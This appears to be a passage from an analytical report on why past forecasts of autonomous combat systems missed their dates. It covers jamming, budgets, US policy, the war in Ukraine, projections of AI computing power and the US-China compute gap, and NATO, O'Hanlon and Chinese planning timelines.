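Skipping tests is also dangerous. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can identify and engage targets automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board cited research on the Patriot when it warned that more autonomy creates new ways for systems to fail.

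### Radio links, jamming and power

Before 2022 the United States used most of its drones where nobody could jam or shoot at them effectively. The Defense Science Board pointed this out in 2012 and warned about jamming. A pilot in Nevada could fly a Predator over Afghanistan by satellite, and the Air Force could send the video back for people to interpret. The early roadmaps had described a race between processors and data links. As long as the enemy did not jam the links, they were good enough, and drones did not have to interpret the video themselves.

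This arrangement used a lot of people, but the United States could afford them. In 2012 it was not unusual for 170 people to support one combat air patrol, a position in the air that drones occupy around the clock.

In Ukraine both sides jam radio signals, and a small attack drone flying low can also lose contact behind a hill or a building. The problem is worst in the last seconds of the attack. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from a tank. In the remaining 18 seconds, its camera takes about 540 pictures, at 30 a second. A small computer can follow the same patch of the image from one picture to the next and steer the drone towards it. The computer does not have to recognise a tank, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

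Better computing does remove this obstacle, and it was already affordable when the war made it necessary. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that captured V2Us, Russia's most autonomous drones, contained a small commercial computer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, the predecessor of the Jetson Thor.

Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy by flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them for ten kilometres or more. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video. A forecaster who knew that jamming would be severe could have expected autonomous drones without foreseeing the use of fibre.

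Gordon Johnson, who led the 2003 Joint Forces Command study, told AFCEA that reliable, long-lasting power was the biggest obstacle. Even a computer that used no power would extend a small drone's flight only slightly, because the motors may use several hundred watts to keep it in the air, while a computer like the Jetson Orin uses a few tens of watts at most.

### Budgets and service preferences

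The X-45A's fate is the clearest case of a delay that faster processors would not have prevented. Its software had met the programme's requirements in 2005, but the Air Force preferred a bomber, the Navy wanted an aircraft for its carriers, and the Pentagon let them pursue separate aircraft. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com, discussed the demise of J-UCAS and quoted Congress's goal for 2010. By then the Pentagon had less than three years left to make a third of the fleet unmanned.

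Combat drones also did not promise to save money soon. Removing the pilot saves the cost of a cockpit and life support, but the aircraft then needs secure links so that people can control its weapons. An expert told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2005 that the cost difference was "a wash" for near-term uses. An air force that already has pilots and fighters has little reason to replace them with something that costs as much and is less proven.

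The Pentagon's planners had little power to overrule such preferences. In 2002 the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that the goals in its drone roadmap "should be considered directive". Three years later Dyke Weatherington, an official on the Pentagon's drone task force, told reporters that the new edition, which still included dates, did not direct "anybody to do anything". In *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, Gilmore reports that Lieutenant General David Deptula, who oversaw the Air Force's drone plans, compared drones with crewed aircraft in the 1920s and thought that replacing fighters and their pilots was a long way off.

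The services were slow to adopt even simple automation. In 2012 the Defense Science Board listed automatic take-off and landing, route planning and automatic return after a lost link as proven technology that the Pentagon underused. Global Hawk had by then been landing automatically for more than a decade. The board estimated that automating take-off and landing would reduce costs that made up 30 per cent of the Predator's operating bill.

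Soldiers' small drones are even better evidence that something besides computing was holding autonomy back, because the board considered their computing directly. In 2012 each drone still needed two people, one to fly it and one to watch the video. The board thought existing software would let one part-time operator manage several drones, and that it would run on "today's laptops and embedded processors".

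The way the Pentagon buys software is part of what held autonomous combat systems back. Its programmes had milestones for hardware, so managers checked whether the vehicle was on schedule and gave less attention to what it could decide for itself. The manufacturer often owned the code too, so the government had to return to the same company for every improvement. The board recommended buying the software separately from the vehicle. GAO also found fast-track programmes struggling with immature technology, and faster chips would help those programmes only if the immature part was the computer.

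### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not prohibit them, as the Center for Public Integrity points out.

The directive did not yet exist when the armed forces missed the goals for 2010, so policy cannot explain the failure. Congress had instead required the Pentagon, in a law for the 2007 budget year, to prefer unmanned systems in new programmes and to certify, before developing a crewed system, that an unmanned one could not do the job.

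Reluctance had more effect later, when the technology was closer. In January 2016 Selva said that the United States could already build autonomous vehicles for use under water, in the air and on land, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. To him, the open question was whether Americans were willing to let them attack. That August he said the Pentagon would not build weapons that were "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction", as Garamone (2016) reported for the department's news service. That decision did not depend on computing power.

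Better computing does make the decision about human approval more pressing. The Center for Public Integrity describes weapons whose designers require a person to approve each attack but could remove that step with only minor changes. An order, which can come overnight, then determines when such a weapon becomes autonomous. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. Until then the Pentagon had revised it once in more than a decade.

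Other countries may be less reluctant than the United States to field autonomous weapons. The CSIS researchers think Russia has moved faster with the V2U partly because it lacks the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries observe. If they are right, a forecast based on American policy would have given planners the wrong date for an adversary's weapons.

### The pressure of war

War has sped up the arrival of unmanned weapons more than any other cause discussed here. Roadside bombs in Iraq created demand for thousands of ground robots, and the hunt for insurgents did the same for armed Predators. O'Hanlon missed this in his forecasts from 2000.

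In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon had rushed drones and robots to war without enough spare parts, trained staff or capacity to handle their video. Troops often learned to use a system in combat, but they also found uses that its designers had not thought of, and the board admired their ingenuity.

Those wars led to more drones but not much more autonomy, because the enemy could not interfere with remote control. The war in Ukraine has led to more of both. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, and the CSIS researchers estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Most Shaheds fly automatically to coordinates that a person has entered and do not choose what to attack.

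A war on this scale also makes skilled people scarce. If every drone needs a pilot, a sensor operator and an engineer, a commander will run out of crews before running out of drones. Imperfect software that lets one crew handle several drones is then worth having, though it would not have been for a peacetime air force with a few hundred expensive aircraft.

Ukraine's software for coordinating drones grew in a similar way, and no roadmap had set a date for it. Volunteers made a digital map in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. They and the army added functions as units asked for them, and the map became Delta, which combines drone video, satellite pictures, reports from civilians and other intelligence.

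The United States has responded to the example by seeking much more money for autonomous warfare. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon asked for roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget, about 240 times as much. Learning how to use the machines will take longer. In September 2026, 15 years after the X-47B's first flight, the Navy opened a centre in Virginia to work out how it will use unmanned systems in battle (DefenseScoop, *unmanned surface vessel* page).

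### Were the forecasts wrong only about the form?

One could argue that the forecasters were right, because they predicted robotic warfare and it came. They imagined jets without cockpits, and the weapons that arrived were plastic quadcopters carrying grenades, but the difference may not matter to a soldier under attack.

By 2016 the Pentagon had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, 40 per cent of all its aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board. That share exceeded the one-third that Congress had wanted for the deep-strike fleet, although most of these drones were small scouts that a soldier could launch by hand. Joint Forces Command was right about why armies would want such machines. Johnson argued in 2003 that a commander could sacrifice every machine in an assault to make things easier for the troops who followed, calling the machines replaceable "silicon and steel". Both sides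 in Ukraine now use drones in much this way.

Armies acquired large numbers of drones, but this did not fulfil the forecast of autonomy, which was the part that depended on computing. The planners expected faster processors to let machines make decisions, so that a force would need fewer people for each weapon. The drones made few decisions, and each strike took several people. Remotely piloted quadcopters should not count as confirming a forecast of autonomous combatants, because by that standard almost any unmanned machine would confirm it.

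The form autonomous weapons take also matters to anyone who spends money based on a forecast. A planner who believed the roadmaps in 2005 would have bought stealthy unmanned jets, and air defences to shoot down the enemy's. Neither would have helped much against thousands of drones costing a few hundred dollars each. The planner would have needed jammers, nets, cheap guns and a factory that could change its designs every few weeks.

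Growth in computing power helped make drones cheap. A speaker quoted by Defense Media Network listed commercial processors and satellite communications among the causes of the growth in drones, and said the processors allowed engineers to put significant autonomy into unmanned systems "at very reasonable costs". A quadcopter is unstable and needs a computer to adjust its motors hundreds of times a second. Chips that could do this became cheap because manufacturers were making them by the billion for phones and other products. Americans registered 181,000 civilian drones in the first two weeks of a national register at the end of 2015, about 16 times the number in the Pentagon's entire fleet.

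The roadmaps used the trend to forecast how powerful the best computer on an aircraft would become. They could have used it to forecast what an adequate computer would cost, which would have pointed towards small, expendable drones but not shown when armies would adopt them. DJI, a Chinese company, began selling its ready-to-fly Phantom quadcopter in 2013, and armies did not start using small attack drones by the hundred thousand until about ten years later, during a war.

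## How fast is computing power expected to grow from here, and for how long?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, but detailed plans for further growth extend only to 2028–2030. Limits on money and electricity would probably end growth at that pace long before 2046. If spending levels off by 2030, the computing power bought each year would grow between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold over twenty years. The computing power a small drone could run on the same electricity would grow much less, perhaps fifty-fold.

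### Projections to 2030

Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI measures these sales in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

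The total stock of AI computing has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The two rates should converge, because if sales grow 2.5-fold each year, older chips soon become a small part of the total, and the total then grows at the same rate as sales.

| Quantity | 2026 | Projection | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
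| Largest AI data centre, H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| Nvidia's yearly output, H100-equivalents | 23 million | nearly 100 million | 2028 |
| TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process | 2-nanometre class | 1.4-nanometre class | 2029 |
| Capacity of all data centres | 103 GW | 200 GW | 2030 |
| Largest AI supercomputer's power use | not given | 9 GW | 2030 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's list of planned sites, and the projections for Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei. The property firm JLL made the forecast for all data centres, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). Epoch AI got the 9-gigawatt figure, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors, by extending an older trend in which power use doubled every year.

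Companies' plans already imply a slowdown. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the planned sites would double it only every ten months. Nvidia's output would about double each year. Companies may announce more sites, but a large one opening before 2028 would probably have to be under construction by now.

Electricity forecasts imply even slower growth in computing. The International Energy Agency expects the power demand of AI data centres to double by 2030 and considers grids a tighter bottleneck than chips (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). OpenAI's recent growth allows a rough estimate of what that means for computing. Its power capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so each watt did about a third more work every year. If power doubles in four years and efficiency keeps rising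 at that rate, computing would grow about sixfold by 2030, compared with 39-fold if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the last generation, but even that gain and twice the power would give only elevenfold growth.

### The limits of fourfold growth

Since 2010 training computation has grown slightly faster than fourfold a year, as Epoch AI notes. Over twenty years even fourfold growth compounds to

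$$4^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

or about a trillion. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, better chips supply a factor of 1,000, and spending has to supply the other billion.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Sustaining fourfold growth would require spending to rise 2.8-fold a year, which would take it past today's world output in four to five years. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. At that pace, AI spending would reach that level in about nine years.

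Electricity sets a similar limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts AI's current use at tens of gigawatts. If it is 30 gigawatts and efficiency keeps rising by a third each year, a trillionfold increase in computing over twenty years would need about 600 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The table shows some other paths. All but the last assume that price-performance doubles every two years.

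| Path from 2026 to 2046 | Growth in computing bought per year | Growth in spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth throughout | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| 2.5-fold growth throughout | 90 million | 90,000 |
| 2.5-fold growth to 2030, then constant spending | 10,000 | 10 |
| Constant spending from now on | 1,000 | none |
| Constant spending, price-performance up 30% a year | 190 | none |

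The third path requires about $10 trillion a year by 2030. The International Energy Agency's forecast involves $4 trillion of spending by 2030. If the $4 trillion is the total for the next four years, it averages $1 trillion a year, so spending would hardly rise.

A shortage of memory may limit growth before a shortage of financing does. The big cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly have to borrow or raise money. But in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Memory is already so scarce that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip.

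The leading AI companies can outgrow the industry for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of what was in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth could continue beyond that point only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy.

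### From 2030 to the mid-2040s

No company has published data-centre plans or chip designs for the 2040s, so forecasts for those years rest on trends and physical limits. If price-performance were as noisy as transistor costs have been, a forecast of thousandfold growth would typically be off by a factor of six, a range of about 160-fold to 6,000-fold. Changes in spending would widen this range.

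Energy efficiency may reach a limit within this period. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient before reaching physical limits. If efficiency improves by a third each year, that would happen in about 2041. The estimated limit and the growth rate are based on slightly different operations, so the date is approximate, but planners should not assume that the trend will last the full twenty years.

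Chipmakers have begun to get around the limits on shrinking transistors by stacking them. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly have at least two layers of processing circuits, and Huawei plans something similar for 2030. Stacking puts more transistors, but also more heat, in the same area. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and it is harder to remove from a small aircraft than from a building with cooling towers.

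### Computers that have to fly

Weight, power and cooling limit how many chips a weapon can carry, and Nvidia's modules for robots show how much these limits matter. The speeds below are for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic and exclude the gain from skipping zeros, which Nvidia includes in its headline figures.

| Module | On sale | Trillion operations per second | Maximum power | Trillion operations per second per watt |
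|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 2018 | 32 | 30 W | 1.1 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 2022 | 138 | 60 W | 2.3 |
| Jetson Thor | 2025 | 517 | 130 W | 4.0 |

Speed rose 16-fold in just under seven years, doubling every 20 months. But maximum power draw more than quadrupled, so speed per watt doubled only every three and a half years. If both trends continued for another twenty years, the module would draw about 10 kilowatts. If power were held fixed instead, speed would rise about fifty-fold over the same period. Using 4-bit numbers doubles the speed again, but designers can't keep halving the length of the numbers.

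The limit is tighter for some aircraft than for others. A quadcopter needs about a quarter of a kilogram of extra battery to run a Jetson Thor at full power for half an hour, and that may be a large part of what it can carry. A jet-powered combat drone has a generator and could probably run a data-centre chip. The same forecast of computing power therefore gives different dates for when each aircraft could carry a given amount of it.

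The speed at which chips read memory is a further constraint. An ordinary language model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each word or piece of a word. A model with 30 billion 4-bit parameters takes up 15 gigabytes. Jetson Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, enough for about 18 words or pieces of words a second. It reads memory only a third faster than Orin, although it calculates almost four times as fast. Nvidia's B300 data-centre chip reads 8,000 gigabytes a second.

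Developers have made faster progress by shrinking the models. They store parameters with fewer bits, remove the ones that matter least, or distil a large model into a small one. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. Such a card can draw more than 500 watts, so those models needed too much power for a small drone. But if the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured in running open models also applied on board, one year of software progress would match more than five years of chip progress. That rate cannot simply continue to 2046, since very small models are reliable only in narrow jobs.

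### Can AI speed up its own development?

All the projections so far assume that people will keep doing the research at about their present pace. The best evidence that this is changing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing and staffing.

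METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines many tests, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

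The size of the effect is less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

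A twenty-year forecast is very sensitive to the pace of progress, because doubling the pace squares the growth factor. Patel and Han's rate of algorithmic progress gives an 8,000-fold gain over twenty years, and twice that rate would give a gain of nearly 70 million-fold.

The acceleration might also feed on itself. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes a year, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings then stays below

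$$\frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5 \text{ years}$$

A steady trend line to 2046 would be useless, because something would run out before then. If each doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the last, because the easy discoveries come first, twenty years contain only eight doublings. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether steady or slowing growth is closer to the truth.

Research also involves work that AI has not sped up as much. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that a large increase in code may not bring an equal increase in research. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project finishes about twice as fast. The other half includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so faster AI research would change the forecast for algorithms much sooner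 than the forecast for hardware.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in its abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be checked and open-ended ones. A test described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports this. In November 2026, Epoch AI staff gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

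METR's finding doesn't contradict this, because it concerns well-specified tasks. The disagreement is over how far the gains will carry over to open-ended ones. An autonomous weapon has to do both kinds, such as landing on a ship, which is easy to score, and deciding whether a lorry near a school is a military target, which isn't.

If acceleration continues and carries over, a planner should expect capable software well before 2046 and give little weight to hardware trends. If organisations set the pace, the software may still come early, but the planner has to allow the usual years for testing, purchase and training. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and forecasters who expect much faster change jointly predicted that AI would remain unsuitable for high-assurance settings until at least 2029. Targeting without human approval is surely such a setting,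 though an army at war may use the software before it meets that standard.

### The gap between the United States and China

American planners also need to know how much computing power an opponent will have. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

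Huawei's Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei site will have 141,000 in early 2028. Meta's largest planned site would by then have 26 times as much, so the gap between the biggest sites could widen.

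The ratio depends on what a planner compares:

| Measure | United States or its company | China or its company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |
| Share of computing in known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 |

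The power figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The gap is largest in output because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each chip is much weaker. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output will stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

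Besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese companies rent computers abroad. This gives them access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this year and an expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It probably helps civilian developers more, since an army would be reluctant to train a secret targeting system on a foreign company's computers. American export policy could also quickly change how much computing China has. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

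A planner who converts the gap into years has to assume a growth rate. When computing grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with a 26th of the supply is about three and a half years behind. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the same ratio puts it more than nine years behind. That country would also have longer to close the gap, because its rival's supply would be growing more slowly.

Extending today's ratio between the United States and China to the 2040s would be a mistake, because it depends on export controls and on machines for making advanced chips, which China may learn to build after 2030. By then, electricity could be a tighter limit than chips in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how fast China is adding power stations.

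The gap in data centres is also a poor guide to the processors a Chinese drone can carry. Samsung made the chip in the Jetson Orin, the module found in Russia's V2U drone, on an 8-nanometre process. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, already mass-produces chips on a denser process. China's shortage of computing could slow the training of new military software, but its factories can already make the kind of processors that guide the most autonomous drones in Ukraine.

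## What dates do defence planners now set for autonomous combat, and on what grounds?

Most defence planners no longer name a year in which machines will fight without continuous human control. O'Hanlon expects revolutionary progress in robotics by 2040 but gives no timetable for particular weapons. NATO's scientists publish no date for autonomous combat, and China's targets of 2027, 2035 and mid-century are for its whole military. The US Air Force has set one of the few firm dates. It wants its first collaborative combat aircraft in service by the end of the decade, though people will still approve their attacks.

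The planners in this group base their dates on expert judgement, political goals, or machines that already fly. None of them works out a date by projecting computing power, as the Pentagon's planners did in 2001 and 2005.

### O'Hanlon's forecast for 2020 to 2040

In 2018 O'Hanlon re-rated the 29 kinds of technology from his 2000 forecast and added ten new ones, including AI. He gave his top rating, "revolutionary", to computing, AI and robotics. He had rated robotics one step too low in 2000. He thought the next two decades might bring faster change than the last two, mainly because of computers.

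O'Hanlon doesn't project computing power to 2040. He cites the growth in transistor counts up to 2015 and argues that even if Moore's law slows, engineers will keep finding uses for the computing they already have. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change* (2022), he added that the slowdown would push designers towards processors with more cores and towards specialised chips. That has happened, and AI chips are the main example. Unlike the Pentagon's old argument, his still holds if chip progress slows, but it gives no way to work out a year from computing power.

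Six years into the period, O'Hanlon's forecast is holding up well. He wrote that swarms of small drones could disable parked aircraft with well-placed explosives, and that many countries would be able to do such things within 20 years. In June 2025 Ukraine hit Russian bombers on their airfields with small drones that it had smuggled close to the bases in lorries. The attack came early in the forecast period, but each of the more than one hundred drones had its own pilot instead of operating autonomously.

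O'Hanlon also expected commanders to let some robots decide when to use force, because a person would be too slow to approve each shot. Russia's V2U drone may already make that decision, depending on the definition. In Ukraine, the stronger reason for autonomy has been jamming, which cuts the pilot off from the drone. O'Hanlon forecast severe jamming too, but in his passage on communications, where he did not connect it with the case for autonomy.

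His top rating could hardly turn out too low, since "revolutionary" has no upper limit. Someone expecting cheap drones and someone expecting machines to plan whole campaigns would both have chosen it. The rating also covers weapons arriving in either 2021 or 2039, so it is little help to an officer deciding when to stop buying tanks.

Military planners have nevertheless taken up the forecast. In June 2020 the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a body in Germany that advises NATO on air power, printed an abridged version of O'Hanlon's paper as reading for a conference. The abridged version kept his conclusion that the next 20 years might be revolutionary, but ended before the ratings and the passage on Moore's law.

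### A robot that stayed ten years away

In a 2018 paper, O'Hanlon repeated General Selva's 2016 estimate that a robot able to decide whom to kill was about a decade away. In 2022, O'Hanlon judged it "likely still close to a decade away". Between the 2016 and 2022 estimates, the expected date moved from about 2026 to about 2032.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the missing piece is a breakthrough with a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, whatever has happened before. The average wait is ten years. After six years without a breakthrough, which has a probability of

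$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

the average wait is still ten years, and an honest forecaster would give the same answer again.

A planner who relies on a computing curve cannot reason like this, because six years of growth should have brought the robot six years closer unless the planner also raised the requirement. Neither Selva nor O'Hanlon published a requirement, so nobody can tell whether it was raised. If the V2U counts as such a robot, Selva's date was about right and O'Hanlon's revision went in the wrong direction.

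### NATO's dates, and how they disappeared

NATO's scientists did publish dates for robotics in the previous edition of their forecast. Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023), in *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, drew on a survey of NATO's network of some 5,000 scientists and engineers, more than 4,000 publications, and a war game with over 200 players. They rated each technology on the nine-level readiness scale and gave a period in which they expected it to mature:

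| Technology | Readiness in 2023 | Expected period | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced robots and autonomous systems | 5–6 | 2025–2030 | High |
| Teams of people and machines | 3–4 | 2030–2035 | High |
| Defences against autonomous systems | 3–4 | 2030–2035 | High |

At level 4 a component works in a laboratory. NATO's experts thus allowed 7 to 12 years for laboratory work to mature, while the Pentagon's planners in 2001 had allowed 15 years from a laboratory demonstration to an operational system. NATO's experts may have expected commercial technology to shorten the wait, or been more optimistic.

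The experts used an impact scale close to O'Hanlon's and put all three kinds of robotics one step below his new rating, at the level he had chosen in 2000 and later regretted. They gave these ratings during the war in Ukraine, and if drones there are the test, they rated robotics too low, as he had.

The 2023 edition mentions autonomous lethal weapons only as "conjecture", in short sketches of what might one day be possible. One describes wasp-sized machines that attack particular people or vehicles, and another has autonomous aircraft replacing every human wingman. Neither has a date. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Developing Future Capabilities* (2023) found very few fully autonomous systems, if any, but expected technological progress to make them possible.

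NATO released the next edition on 9 April 2025. The Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* replaces the list of technologies with six broad trends, such as a "race for AI and quantum superiority". It draws on a review of NATO's research programmes, several surveys of NATO experts and two workshops held in 2024. Staff also used AI tools to look for themes in national strategies and think-tank reports. One chart plots the six trends by their impact and by when they will reach "full maturity", but its time axis marks only the years 2025 and 2045.

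The writers give no year for autonomous combat, though they cite an expert estimate that reliable quantum computers will exist by 2029. They expect AI to improve command and give officers a better picture of the battlefield. They write that allied forces require people to stay "in the loop" because the software is still imperfect and relying on it too heavily could escalate a war. They consider the long-term effects of AI less predictable than those of automation, which may be why they avoid dates. They do not project computing power either, but they note that AI will need a lot of data and energy.

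Two days after the 2025 edition came out, a NATO workshop discussed the purpose of such forecasts. *Science and technology trends* (2025), a summary from Wilton Park, the British government's conference centre, says the scientist's job is to give a best estimate of when each capability will mature. The public forecast gave no such estimate for autonomous weapons. A classified second volume contains detailed recommendations and may contain dates, but outsiders cannot assess it. This omission matters because NATO took account of these trends in its latest science and technology strategy, which replaced one from 2018.

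### Does NATO treat technology as an outside force?

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, accuses NATO's forecasters of technological determinism, that is, of treating innovation as something that happens to governments, when institutions, laws and public attitudes also shape it. It also criticises them for extending present trends in a straight line, ignoring artificial superintelligence, and not disclosing how many experts they surveyed or how they chose them.

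The first charge is partly unfair. As evidence of NATO's outlook, the article quotes a statement that critical technologies will shape geopolitical competition. But the sentence continues, and its second half is about competition driving technology in return. NATO's forecasters also discuss shortages of skilled people and the growing power of private companies. (The article, drafted with help from GPT-4o, also dates the NATO forecast to 2023, two years too early.)

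Still, the criticism identifies a real gap in forecasts of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled a combat drone because its services wanted different aircraft, and jamming created a demand for autonomy that had barely existed in Afghanistan. NATO's forecasters acknowledge such influences in general terms, but never work out how any of them, such as a long war, would bring forward or delay a weapon's arrival.

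The complaint about method is the strongest. A survey of 30 people who all work on drones means something different from a survey of 3,000 scientists in every field. The article recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This would show whether the experts disagreed, but it would not ensure that their answers were correct. NATO had also been more open in 2023, when it published readiness levels, periods and an appendix on its survey.

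The article is correct about superintelligence. The NATO Science and Technology Organization devotes only one sentence to artificial general intelligence, saying that if it comes, its effects on research will be "even more revolutionary" than those of today's generative AI. The organization does not discuss what a much earlier arrival would mean for weapons that NATO members are buying now.

### China's goals for 2027, 2035 and mid-century

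China's published dates are political goals rather than forecasts. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, set goals of basically completing the modernisation of the armed forces by 2035 and making them "world-class" by mid-century. In 2020 the Communist Party added a goal for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the army's founding. It also called for faster combined development of mechanisation, "informatisation" (networks and digital systems) and "intelligentisation" (building AI into weapons, command and planning).

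Chinese official texts give few details about intelligent warfare. The white paper said that war was moving towards its informatised form and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the party congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Neither text gives a year in which machines should select targets themselves. A separate civilian plan from 2017 sets an industrial goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

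Some Chinese officers, writing under their own names, go further and expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought to keep up. *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study by the American analyst Elsa Kania, brought this idea to Western readers. O'Hanlon cites it when he warns that China or Russia may soon lead in military AI. Officers' articles in military newspapers can show what the army is debating, but they do not commit it to anything.

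Western officials have also linked the 2027 goal to Taiwan, which its public wording does not do. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that, according to American intelligence, Xi had told the army to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. He may well have been right about the order, but readiness for an invasion depends on ships, missiles and training as well as AI. An American planner who takes 2027 as the date for Chinese autonomous weapons therefore assumes both that the modernisation goal refers to invading Taiwan and that readiness to invade includes having autonomous weapons, neither of which the official text states.

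### American and British plans

The Pentagon now plans for AI on a timescale of months. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Hegseth also wanted the department to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.

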